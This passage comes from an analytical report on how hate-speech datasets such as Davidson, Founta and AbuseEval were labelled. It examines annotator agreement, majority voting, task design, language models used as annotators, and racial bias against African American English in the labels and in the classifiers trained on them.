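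### Agreement, and who did the labelling

To test the guidelines, three of the paper's authors independently labelled 100 random training tweets. All three agreed on 63. Two of them agreed with each other on 88, while the third agreed with them on only 67 and 70. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. With P for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

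The average agreement between two annotators was (88 + 67 + 70) / 300, or 0.75, so a kappa of 0.61 implies a chance agreement of about 0.36. If the 100 tweets had come from all of OLID, about four in five would have been not abusive, and chance agreement would have been around 0.65. So the tweets almost certainly came only from the offensive ones. That makes 0.61 a better result than it might seem, because the annotators had no easy harmless tweets to agree on.

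After discussing their disagreements, the three annotators labelled the same 100 tweets again and reached a kappa of 0.86. This figure is much less informative than the earlier 0.61, because people who have just discussed a set of tweets will tend to agree about them, and they could have learned the answers as much as the rules. The 0.61 is a safer estimate of agreement on new tweets, though clearer guidelines may have raised that agreement somewhat.

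The disputes were of three main kinds:

- Annotators found it hard to separate a negative opinion from implicit abuse. In one tweet, the author remarked sarcastically that gun control should mean keeping your guns away from thieves and children. Only one of the three first labelled this implicit abuse, but after the discussion it became the final label. It's hard to see which person or group the tweet insults.
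- They disagreed about borderline words, such as "weirdo" and "blathering".
- They read irony and sarcasm differently when they couldn't see the conversation.

According to the data statement in the *AbuseEval* repository, a single annotator then labelled the full dataset. She was a 23-year-old Russian with a background in computational linguistics, and one of the three who had tested the guidelines. The abuse labels are therefore one person's decisions, whereas the Davidson and Founta datasets use majority labels. Caselli and colleagues don't report whether she was the annotator who had disagreed with the other two. They suggest that crowdsourcing with native speakers of different ages and backgrounds would give more varied judgments.

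Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) have since checked part of her work in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*. Five students at an American university, all with a background in linguistics, labelled all 798 implicit tweets as abuse of an identity group, other abuse or no abuse. The majority label was identity abuse for 395 tweets, other abuse for 393 and no abuse for only 10.

This is good evidence that few of the implicit labels are plainly wrong, but it's weaker than the figure of 788 out of 798 suggests. The students saw only supposedly abusive tweets, and if they knew this, they had reason to expect abuse in every one. Their kappa was also only 0.54, though some of the disagreement was about the kind of abuse. A tweet that began "Great Gun Control! Takes Concentration and Steady Hand!" got at least one vote for each of the three labels. Parent and colleagues found that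 many of the most disputed tweets needed more context. Their check also couldn't find abuse among the tweets that AbuseEval labels not abusive.

### Four tweets under five schemes

No tweet has published labels from all the schemes, but one can take a tweet with a real label from one of them and work out what the others would probably make of it. The tweets in this comparison are:

- "He. Is. A. Sociopath.", from AbuseEval, where the author goes on to describe such people as incapable of empathy
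- "Wonder how many children he molested", also from AbuseEval
- "I ain't never seen a b\*tch so obsessed with they n\*gga", from the Davidson dataset, where the author then admits to being just as obsessed
- a tweet from the Founta dataset about how you flourish once you leave behind "n\*ggas who don't eat they food cold"

The labels of the last two come from Yin and Zubiaga.

| | Sociopath | Molested | Obsessed | Flourish |
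|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive or neither (inferred) | Offensive or neither (inferred) | Offensive (real) | Offensive (inferred) |
| Founta | Abusive or normal (inferred) | Abusive or normal (inferred) | Abusive or hateful (inferred) | Hateful (real) |
| OLID, level A | Offensive (real) | Offensive (real) | Offensive (inferred) | Offensive (inferred) |
| OLID, levels B and C | Targeted, individual (inferred) | Targeted, individual (inferred) | Untargeted (inferred) | Untargeted (inferred) |
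| Profanity rule | Implicit (inferred) | Implicit (inferred) | Explicit (inferred) | Explicit (inferred) |
| AbuseEval | Explicit (real) | Implicit (real) | Not abusive (inferred) | Not abusive (inferred) |

The first two tweets must have "offensive" labels in OLID, because Caselli and colleagues gave abuse labels only to tweets that OLID labels offensive.

The Obsessed and Flourish tweets use the n-word in a friendly or neutral way, as many Black Americans do. Yin and Zubiaga report that Davidson's workers consistently labelled such uses offensive, and the Flourish tweet's Davidson label is inferred from this. They think the difference from the Founta label comes from the instructions, since Davidson's team had told workers not to judge by a word alone. Both tweets would be offensive under OLID's definition, which includes any profanity. AbuseEval would probably label them not abusive, as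 it does "N\*gga we're going next week".

The Sociopath and Molested tweets insult a person without swearing. Founta's definition of "abusive" mentions profanity, so a worker who applied it strictly would label them "normal", but one who noticed the insult would have no better label than "abusive". Because the tweets don't attack a group, Davidson's workers would have to choose between "offensive" and "neither". They would probably never have seen these tweets, though, since Davidson's team collected only tweets containing a Hatebase term.

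## How votes became labels and how far labels depend on the task

One annotator assigned AbuseEval's final labels, but the labels in the Davidson and Founta datasets come from votes. A tweet that all three workers considered hate speech gets the same label as one that only two did, and a tweet with a single vote for hate speech doesn't count as hate speech. Workers disagree about hate speech more than about swearing, so this way of counting affects the hate class most.

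### Two votes out of three

Three workers judged 92.0% of the Davidson tweets, and four to nine judged the rest, according to the appendix of *HateCheck*. Some tweets got extra votes because their judgments seemed unreliable, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Hate Speech and Offensive Language*. Davidson and colleagues dropped tweets without a majority. With three workers, two matching votes decide the label, so there is no majority only when each worker picks a different label.

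They also report how many tweets would have kept their label if the vote had to be unanimous:

| Label | Majority | Unanimous | Unanimous as a share of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | about a quarter |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

A small calculation helps to interpret the last column. Suppose a share p of all workers on the platform would call a tweet hate speech, and three workers are drawn at random. The chance that at least two vote for hate speech is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the chance that all three do is p³. The same method works for five voters, with three votes needed.

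| Workers who would vote "hate speech" | At least 2 of 3 do | All 3 do | At least 3 of 5 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 6% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% | 94% |

If one worker in five would call each of 1,000 tweets hate speech, about 20% of the votes will be for hate speech, but a majority vote will give that label to only about 100 of the tweets with three voters and about 60 with five. Majority voting makes a label rarer than its share of the votes when fewer than half of the workers usually choose it, and more common when more than half do. Adding voters strengthens the effect. Outvoting the minority may be right if those workers are careless, and wrong if they recognise a slur that the others don't know.

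If three workers vote on tweets that divide workers evenly, 12.5% of the tweets get a unanimous hate vote and 50% get a hate majority, so a quarter of the hate labels are unanimous. The share in the Davidson dataset is about the same. For "offensive", a 70% share corresponds to tweets on which nearly nine in ten workers agree. The hate class surely mixes clear cases with disputed ones, so not every hate label was decided by chance, but many would probably change if three other workers voted.

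The Davidson file includes the number of votes for each label, so researchers can apply a different rule, such as labeling a tweet hate speech if at least one worker voted for that label. The Founta file has only the winning label and its number of votes. If a tweet is labeled "abusive" with three votes, the file doesn't show whether the other two workers thought it was hateful or harmless.

### Five votes and four labels

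At least four of the five workers agreed on 55.9% of the original 80,000 Founta tweets. The winning label had three votes on 36.6% of the tweets and only two on 7.5%. Founta and colleagues consider this very strong agreement. But on 44% of the tweets, at least two workers chose a different label from the final one, even though most of the dataset was sampled at random and so is presumably easy to judge.

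The 7.5% figure is odd because, with five votes and four labels, a label can win outright with two votes only if the other three workers each choose a different label. A two-two-one split, which is a tie, should be more common than that. Founta and colleagues left ties out of the agreement figures in their trial rounds, but they don't explain whether they dropped ties from the full dataset, collected more votes or broke the ties somehow.

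### What the 92% agreement score measures

Davidson and colleagues report an agreement score of 92%, which came from CrowdFlower. The platform weights each worker's vote by "trust", which is the worker's accuracy on test questions, according to *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021). Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, a help page from the company that now runs the platform, gives the formula:

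confidence in a label = total trust of the workers who chose it / total trust of all workers who voted

If workers with trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8 vote "offensive" and one with 0.7 votes "hate speech", the confidence in "offensive" is 1.7 / 2.4, or 71%. The 92% is presumably the average over all tweets. Without weighting by trust, the shares in the first table give an average of about 89%. The difference could come from outvoted workers having lower trust scores.

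The formula doesn't subtract the agreement that workers would reach by chance. When three equally trusted workers produce a majority, the score is at least 67%. Chance agreement is also high because one label is much more common than the others. The published shares are consistent with votes of about 72% offensive, 19% neither and 9% hate speech. If workers had voted at random in those proportions, the tweets with a majority would still have had an average score of about 80%.

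The same shares allow a rough estimate of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two workers judging the same tweet agreed about 77% of the time, and random votes would agree about 56% of the time, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or just under 0.5. This estimate assumes that every tweet had three votes, but it is probably a better measure of the workers' agreement than 92%. Agreement on hate speech may be worse than the overall kappa, since most of the agreement is on the other two labels.

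Rahman and colleagues point out that kappa can be very low when one label is rare, even if people mostly agree. Their annotators answered several smaller questions about each tweet, such as whom it targeted, and also judged whether it was hateful. For that yes-or-no label, they report a raw agreement of 72%, a kappa of 0.16, and a Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, of 0.58. For two labels, a kappa of 0.16 at 72% agreement implies a chance agreement of 67%, which requires about 21% of the votes to be "hateful" (0.21² + 0.79² = 0.67). Only 14% of their tweets ended up with that label, so combining the votes into labels reduced the hateful share by about a third.

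### The papers and the files

The Davidson file has 19 fewer tweets than the paper reports, which is too small a gap to matter. The shares seem to differ more, since the paper gives 5% hate speech and 76% offensive and the file has 5.8% and 77.4%. The team probably calculated the paper's percentages from the 25,000 tweets it sent out for labelling, then truncated them instead of rounding. The file's counts of 1,430 hate speech, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 neither are 5.7%, 76.8% and 16.65% of 25,000, and truncating these gives the paper's figures.

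The Founta file is harder to reconcile with its paper. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports 53,851 normal, 27,150 abusive, 14,029 spam and 4,965 hateful tweets. Abusive and hateful tweets therefore make up 32% of the file, but those two labels got 18.5% of the votes in the 2018 paper.

The 20,000 tweets that the team added after publication would explain this if they were all boosted, since the mixture formula from the section on sampling then predicts a share of about 31%. The share should have stayed at about 18% if the added tweets had the same mix as the first 80,000, and fallen to about 16% if they were all random. The team hasn't published the composition of the added tweets, but nearly all of them were probably boosted, since that fits far better than the alternatives.

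By the same estimates, about 70% of the votes on boosted tweets were "abusive" and 16% were "hateful", compared with roughly 3% and 6% on random tweets.

| Label | Votes in the paper | Votes expected if the extra tweets were boosted (inferred) | Tweets with this label in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 11% | about 23% | 27.2% |
| Hateful | 7.5% | about 9% | 5.0% |
| Both | 18.5% | about 32% | 32.1% |

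The totals match, but the abusive share is higher among the labels than among the expected votes, and the hateful share is little more than half as high. Majority voting should raise the share of a common label and lower that of a disputed one in this way. The expected votes are calculated from rounded figures in the paper's text, so the exact sizes of the shifts aren't reliable.

Researchers who downloaded the tweets by their IDs got different versions again. Madukwe and colleagues cite a team that could find about 69,000 tweets, of which 20% were abusive and 4% hateful. Abusive tweets disappear faster than others, partly because Twitter suspends accounts. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) report in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* that in 2019 they could still retrieve 55% of the tweets labelled normal or spam, but only 39% of those labelled abusive or hateful. Two studies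 that report using the Founta dataset may therefore have used quite different label distributions.

### Identical tweets with different labels

The 8,000 or so repeated entries in the released Founta file are copies of about 2,000 texts. Removing the copies left Rahman and colleagues with 91,951 tweets. The hateful share was then 4.96%, almost unchanged, so the copies have little effect on the label distribution.

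Repeated texts matter more for testing classifiers. Each one appears about five times on average. If researchers train a classifier on a random 80% of the file, almost every repeated text in the test set will also be in the training set, so about a tenth of the test set will be texts used in training.

The copies also happen to test how consistent the labels are, because different workers voted on the same words. Awal and colleagues found that most of the retweets had inconsistent labels. One tweet demanding that producers "f\*\*king hire trans boys to play trans boys" is labeled hateful in one row and normal in another. Another, whose author complains about being so annoying that "I even p\*ss myself off", is labeled normal in one row and abusive in another.

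Copies of the same tweet can get different labels even when every worker is careful. Suppose that 70% of all workers would call a tweet abusive and the rest would call it normal. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would label it abusive 84% of the time, so two panels would disagree 27% of the time. If the tweet appears five times, there is a 59% chance that the copies don't all get the same label. Anyone who removes the copies also has to decide which label to keep, and keeping the first row leaves that to chance.

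Awal and colleagues also looked for inconsistent labels among similar tweets. They trained five classifiers on each dataset, picked out the tweets that at least three got wrong, and searched for the tweet with the most similar wording to each. In the Davidson dataset, this selected 934 of the 1,430 hate speech tweets, and for 760 of those (81%) the most similar tweet was labelled offensive. The researchers see this as a sign of inconsistent annotation, but the retweets are much better evidence. A tweet picked at random would have been labelled offensive almost as often, because 77% of all tweets in the dataset are, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar meaning, particularly for slurs.

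### The same tweets on five different screens

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of the task changes the labels. They recruited 917 workers in the United States through Prolific in late 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. Every design used the same definitions and 3,000 Davidson tweets, with three votes per tweet. Workers could label a tweet both hateful and offensive.

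| Design | Votes for offensive | Votes for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: hate speech first, then offensive, tweet by tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: offensive first, then hate speech, tweet by tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

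The share of hate speech votes is a quarter higher in design D than in design A, although the tweets and definitions were the same. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers on the single screen may have ticked one box and moved on, or may have thought too hard about the difference between the two labels. In designs D and E, workers went through the same tweets twice, and fatigue may have affected the second round. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

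An earlier pilot found a larger effect of question order. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes its design, in which 1,007 workers labelled 20 Davidson tweets. The hate speech share was 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the larger experiment, the corresponding gap between designs B and C was only 1.4 points, so the pilot's seven-point gap may be due in large part to its use of only 20 tweets.

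Kern and colleagues deliberately chose many disputed tweets. The 2017 workers had been unanimous on only 36% of the sample, compared with about two thirds of the whole dataset, so layout would probably matter less for a typical Davidson tweet. According to the published make-up of the sample, 25.9% of the 2017 workers' votes on these tweets were for hate speech. That is close to the 26.8% from design A, the design most like the original task, even though the new workers had different options and voted five years later.

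Designs that produce similar totals can still label many individual tweets differently. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of designs using Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would occur even if two panels of three workers used the same screen. The researchers didn't run any design twice, so we can't tell how much.

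The effect on classifiers was modest. The team trained BERT on the votes from each design and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. On a test set with votes from all five designs, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Classifiers didn't do better when their training and test votes came from the same design.

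In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), another team relabelled 400 random Davidson tweets. The new labels matched the originals for 51% to 77% of the tweets, depending on the annotators and instructions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was below zero every time. An annotator who labelled every tweet "offensive" would match about 77% of the original labels.

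### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to label data, and the models' labels may also depend on how the task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the 3,000 tweets to seven models under twelve task designs and repeated each combination three times. The designs varied the order of the questions, whether a model saw one tweet or six at once, and whether it had to state its confidence.

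Unlike the experiment with human workers, this one has a baseline for how much the labels vary when a model repeats the same task. The median kappa was 0.91 for these repeats and 0.76 when the design changed, so most of the disagreement here comes from the design. Agreement with the majority of the human workers was lower still, at 0.54.

The choice of model mattered even more for the share of tweets labelled as hate speech. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Some of that range is due to small and old models, which a careful researcher might not use today.

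Asking both questions together lowered the share of offensive labels by about six points among human workers but raised it by almost three points among the models. Testing a questionnaire on people is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer it. Models also differed from one another. Showing six tweets at once raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four.

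### The same tweets with the conversation

Founta's workers saw each tweet on its own. Menini and colleagues tested what happens when workers can also read the preceding tweets. They used the tweet IDs to find 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Three native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, judged whether each tweet was abusive after reading the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets without the thread.

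| Labels | Abusive tweets out of 8,018 |
|---|---|
| Original Founta labels (abusive or hateful) | 1,931 (24%) |
| New labels, tweet alone | 1,472 (18%) |
| New labels, with the conversation | 800 (10%) |

Workers labelled nearly half as many tweets abusive when they could read the conversation. In one example, a user announces plans to phone someone and ask whether they are "f\*cking handling" an email or ignoring it. The reply, "I'm f\*cking hanging up now", seems aggressive on its own but is a joke in answer to the first tweet. Workers also relied less on swear words. The correlation (phi coefficient) between containing a profanity and being labelled abusive fell from 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet to 0.39 when they saw the conversation.

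Any of three changes could have caused the drop from 24% to 18%, which was unrelated to context. The new workers were native speakers, used different instructions, and voted in groups of three instead of five.

Menini and colleagues also observe that longer conversations led to fewer abusive labels, from 12% with one earlier tweet to 6% with more than five. Part of this drop comes from the tweets themselves, because workers labeled tweets from the long threads abusive less often even when they saw them alone, at 14% compared with 20% for the shortest threads. Still, showing the conversation removed 56% of the abusive labels in the long threads and 42% in the shortest ones, so length seems to have made some difference.

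The 10% can't be applied to the whole Founta dataset. The sample includes only tweets that had earlier tweets in the thread and were still online in 2019, when most of the abusive ones had gone. Deleted tweets also left gaps in some conversations. Menini and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of Wikipedia discussions in which context made comments seem more toxic rather than milder, though that comparison used only 250 comments.

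Classifiers reproduced the labels made with context less accurately. Trained on the same number of abusive and other tweets, BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on the labels for single tweets and at most 0.78 on those made with the conversation, even when its input included the conversation. Scores on single tweets may be high partly because workers and classifiers relied on the same swear words.

### Who labelled the Founta tweets

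Founta and colleagues asked their workers about themselves. Two thirds were men, 62% were aged 31 or younger, and 58% had an annual income below €10,000. They came from 114 countries, but 48% came from Venezuela, 9.8% from the United States, 6.3% from Egypt and 4% from India.

If every worker had labelled the same number of tweets, about 46% of the five-person panels would have had a Venezuelan majority and 60% would have had no American. The workers didn't all do so, and the paper doesn't break the votes down by country, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, most labels for English tweets probably came from people who had learned English as a second language and didn't live where most of the slang came from. They might have missed veiled insults, or taken friendly swearing for abuse because they knew the words mainly as swear words.

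Nobody can check this with the released file, because it doesn't link each vote to a worker. The native speakers in Menini and colleagues' study labeled fewer tweets abusive than the original workers, which would fit the second possibility, but their task also differed in other ways. Nationality is a crude measure of language skills, and Founta and colleagues didn't report a language test.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of 109 people labelling misogynistic tweets, found that their political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with experts, and that their traits also affected how many tweets they marked as hate speech. Founta and colleagues didn't ask about any of these, and Davidson and colleagues describe their workers only as CrowdFlower users.

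A more varied group of workers wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because each tweet gets only a few votes. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' traits affect labels for offensive and hateful language, warns that many items will be labelled only by members of majority groups. A tweet insulting a small minority would then be labelled by people outside it, and even if one member of that minority were on a panel of five, the other four could outvote them.

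## African American English in the labels and in the classifiers

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans use. Linguists also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language, as *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) notes. AAE has its own grammar and word uses. For example, "he be working out" means that he works out regularly, and "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. The paper also found a similar bias against AAE in the labels of the Davidson and Founta datasets.

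### How a word list leads to a dialect penalty

The Davidson team searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, and the Founta team used Hatebase words to choose the tweets for its boosted sample. Some of these words are insults in one community and ordinary in another, as with the friendly use of "n\*gga" among Black Americans.

Searching for words such as "n\*gga" and "b\*tch" brings in a lot of African American English (AAE). In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write AAE with 14.5 million by people who mostly write "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of white Americans. "N\*gga" appears in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The AAE tweets make up 7% of the collection, but about 53% of the tweets containing "n\*gga" and about 21% of those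 containing "b\*tch".

Annotators see each tweet without its author or conversation. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that in their test split of the Davidson dataset, annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets offensive or hateful, compared with 83% of all tweets. For the Founta dataset, the figures are 71% and 32%. AbuseEval's rule that a tweet is not abusive if its meaning depends on an unseen conversation would probably have prevented some of these labels.

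Hardly any of the AAE in these tweets has a harmless label. A classifier trained on them can therefore learn to associate abuse with spellings and phrases that no annotator objected to, such as "finna" for "about to", simply because they appear alongside words that annotators found objectionable.

### Dialect in the Davidson and Founta labels

To measure the link, Sap's team needed to know the dialect of each tweet. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had published in 2016. It learned from about 60 million tweets with locations which words are typical of neighbourhoods with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE. Sap and colleagues correlated this probability with each label:

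| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Neither | −0.414 |
| Founta | Hateful | 0.141 |
| Founta | Abusive | 0.355 |
| Founta | Spam | −0.102 |
| Founta | Normal | −0.307 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that the dialect estimate accounts for about 18% of the variation in whether a tweet is labelled offensive. The Davidson workers were in the United States, while nearly half of the Founta workers were in Venezuela, so unfamiliarity with American slang can't fully explain the correlation.

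Sap's team then trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false positive rates by dialect. With the Davidson labels, the classifier wrongly assigned "offensive" to 46.3% of the AAE tweets that had another label, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned tweets. With the Founta labels, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The Founta classifier also wrongly labelled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had given another label, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

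The 46.3% false positive rate includes hate speech that the classifier labeled "offensive", so it doesn't mean that the classifier flags almost half of harmless AAE tweets. The published accuracy and error rates imply that only about 8% of the AAE test tweets had a label other than "offensive". If about 3% were "neither", the other 5% or so were hate speech. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner figure because it merges Founta's "abusive" and "hateful" labels into "toxic" and leaves out spam. Its classifier flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets, while its overall accuracy and F1 imply a rate of about 5% for all harmless tweets.

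The gap also appears outside the two datasets. Sap's team ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets with estimated dialects and on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The figures are the average probabilities that the classifiers gave to each label:

| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
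| Abusive (Founta) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew more about them. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five judgments of each under three conditions, with different workers for each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the shares of "yes" answers for AAE tweets:

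| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

Counting "maybe" as half a yes, all of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%.

The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but it probably overstates the effect of knowing the dialect. The extra instructions also told workers that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, so some workers may just have followed them. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap's team acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers. The experiment also had no independent set of correct labels, so it can't show whether the better-informed workers overlooked real abuse in AAE tweets. *Handling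 Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, warns that priming can also reinforce annotators' implicit biases.

A later study by Sap's group, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic (summarised in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

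### The same comparison on five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy, one by Waseem (2016) that feminist and anti-racism activists labelled, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues (2017). They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each dialect group and counted how often each classifier assigned each label.

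| Training dataset | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
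| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only ratio below 1 is for a label the classifier almost never used, probably because most of the racist tweets in its training data were anti-Muslim. The ratio of 2.0 for Waseem's dataset suggests that hiring activists instead of crowd workers doesn't remove the problem.

### Other explanations for the gap

The word-based dialect model and the annotators might be relying on the same words. If the model treats "n\*gga" as evidence of AAE and annotators treat it as evidence of abuse, AAE scores and abuse labels will correlate even if nobody reacts to dialect as such. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) raise this possibility themselves in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*. The survey participants who stated their race are the best check, since no model had to infer it. For them the ratio falls from about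 2.1 to about 1.5, so a gap remains. Part of the fall would be expected even without this overlap in words, because many Black Americans don't write AAE on Twitter. The sample is also small, with 374 Black participants.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compare how often classifiers flag each group's tweets, which shows bias only if the groups' true rates of abuse are similar. They concede that they can't rule out a difference. Sap's team state the same assumption for their comparisons on ordinary tweets. Their false positive rates don't need this assumption but depend on the annotators' labels. Xia and colleagues point out that if annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets offensive, flagging those tweets counts as correct, so the real false positive rate is higher than the measured one.

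The Founta classifier flagged 28.9% of AAE tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones as abusive or hateful, a gap of 14.8 points. Founta and colleagues estimated that at most 3% of all tweets are abusive. Even if twice that rate, 6%, of AAE tweets were abusive and no white-aligned ones were, the difference would account for only roughly 6 of the 14.8 points.

Keywords explain some of the gap between AAE and white-aligned tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the comparison using only tweets that contain "n\*gga". The Davidson classifier flagged more than 99% of these in both groups, and it labelled the white-aligned tweets hate speech slightly more often (64.5% against 57.8%). Given how often each group uses "n\*gga" and "b\*tch", these two words account for at most about a quarter of the Davidson classifier's total gap. The rest must come from other vocabulary, spelling or grammar.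 A gap also remained in some of the keyword tests. Among tweets containing "b\*tch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hateful, against 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets.

Topics don't seem to explain much beyond this. Davidson and Bhattacharya sorted 75,023 Founta tweets into 30 topics, and only two were strongly linked to abuse labels. One, with personal attacks and pornography, was slightly less common in AAE. The other consisted of casual cursing such as "i hate ole dusty \*ss mississippi", and few of its typical tweets seem to attack anyone. It made up more than half of the expected content of a tweet with an 80% probability of being AAE.

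### Attempts to remove the bias

Xia and colleagues tried to make a classifier ignore dialect. Their program has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier predicts the label from those numbers, and an adversary tries to predict the dialect from them. The team trained the encoder to help the classifier while reducing the adversary to guessing:

loss = α × (error in the label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

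They set α to 0.05. On the Founta data, the share of AAE tweets wrongly classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson data, the share wrongly classified as offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Only 49 of the AAE test tweets had a harmless label, which left little room for improvement and made any change hard to measure.

Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on the Founta data. In one, to make the classifier learn what dialect couldn't explain, they trained it together with a second model that used only the dialect estimate, then discarded the second model. In another, they kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier to learn. They also tried changing labels by having GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they relabeled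 the original as harmless too. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labeled toxic.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Dialect helper | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest tweets only | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

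Changing the labels worked best, but about two thirds of the gap between Black and white authors remained. The F1 score for toxic tweets fell by 0.7 points, which may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same bias. Zhou's team agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 label changes. But GPT-3 often removed the swearing along with the dialect, turning "that n\*gga" into "that guy", so the experiment doesn't show whether the dialect or the swearing had caused the original label. The team warns against building real datasets this way.

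On the Davidson data, the dialect helper lowered the share of harmless AAE tweets that were flagged from 24.76% to 22.86%. These percentages match 26 and 24 out of 105 tweets, so the improvement may be a difference of two tweets.

Others report more success. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined a general classifier with a specialised one for AAE and found substantially less bias with little loss of performance. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a method that gives less weight to training tweets whose word pairs are closely tied to one label. The method reduced bias against AAE across all labels, including on the Davidson data. These results don't solve the problem of testing a fix on a dataset with so few harmless AAE tweets.

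### Swear words or grammar

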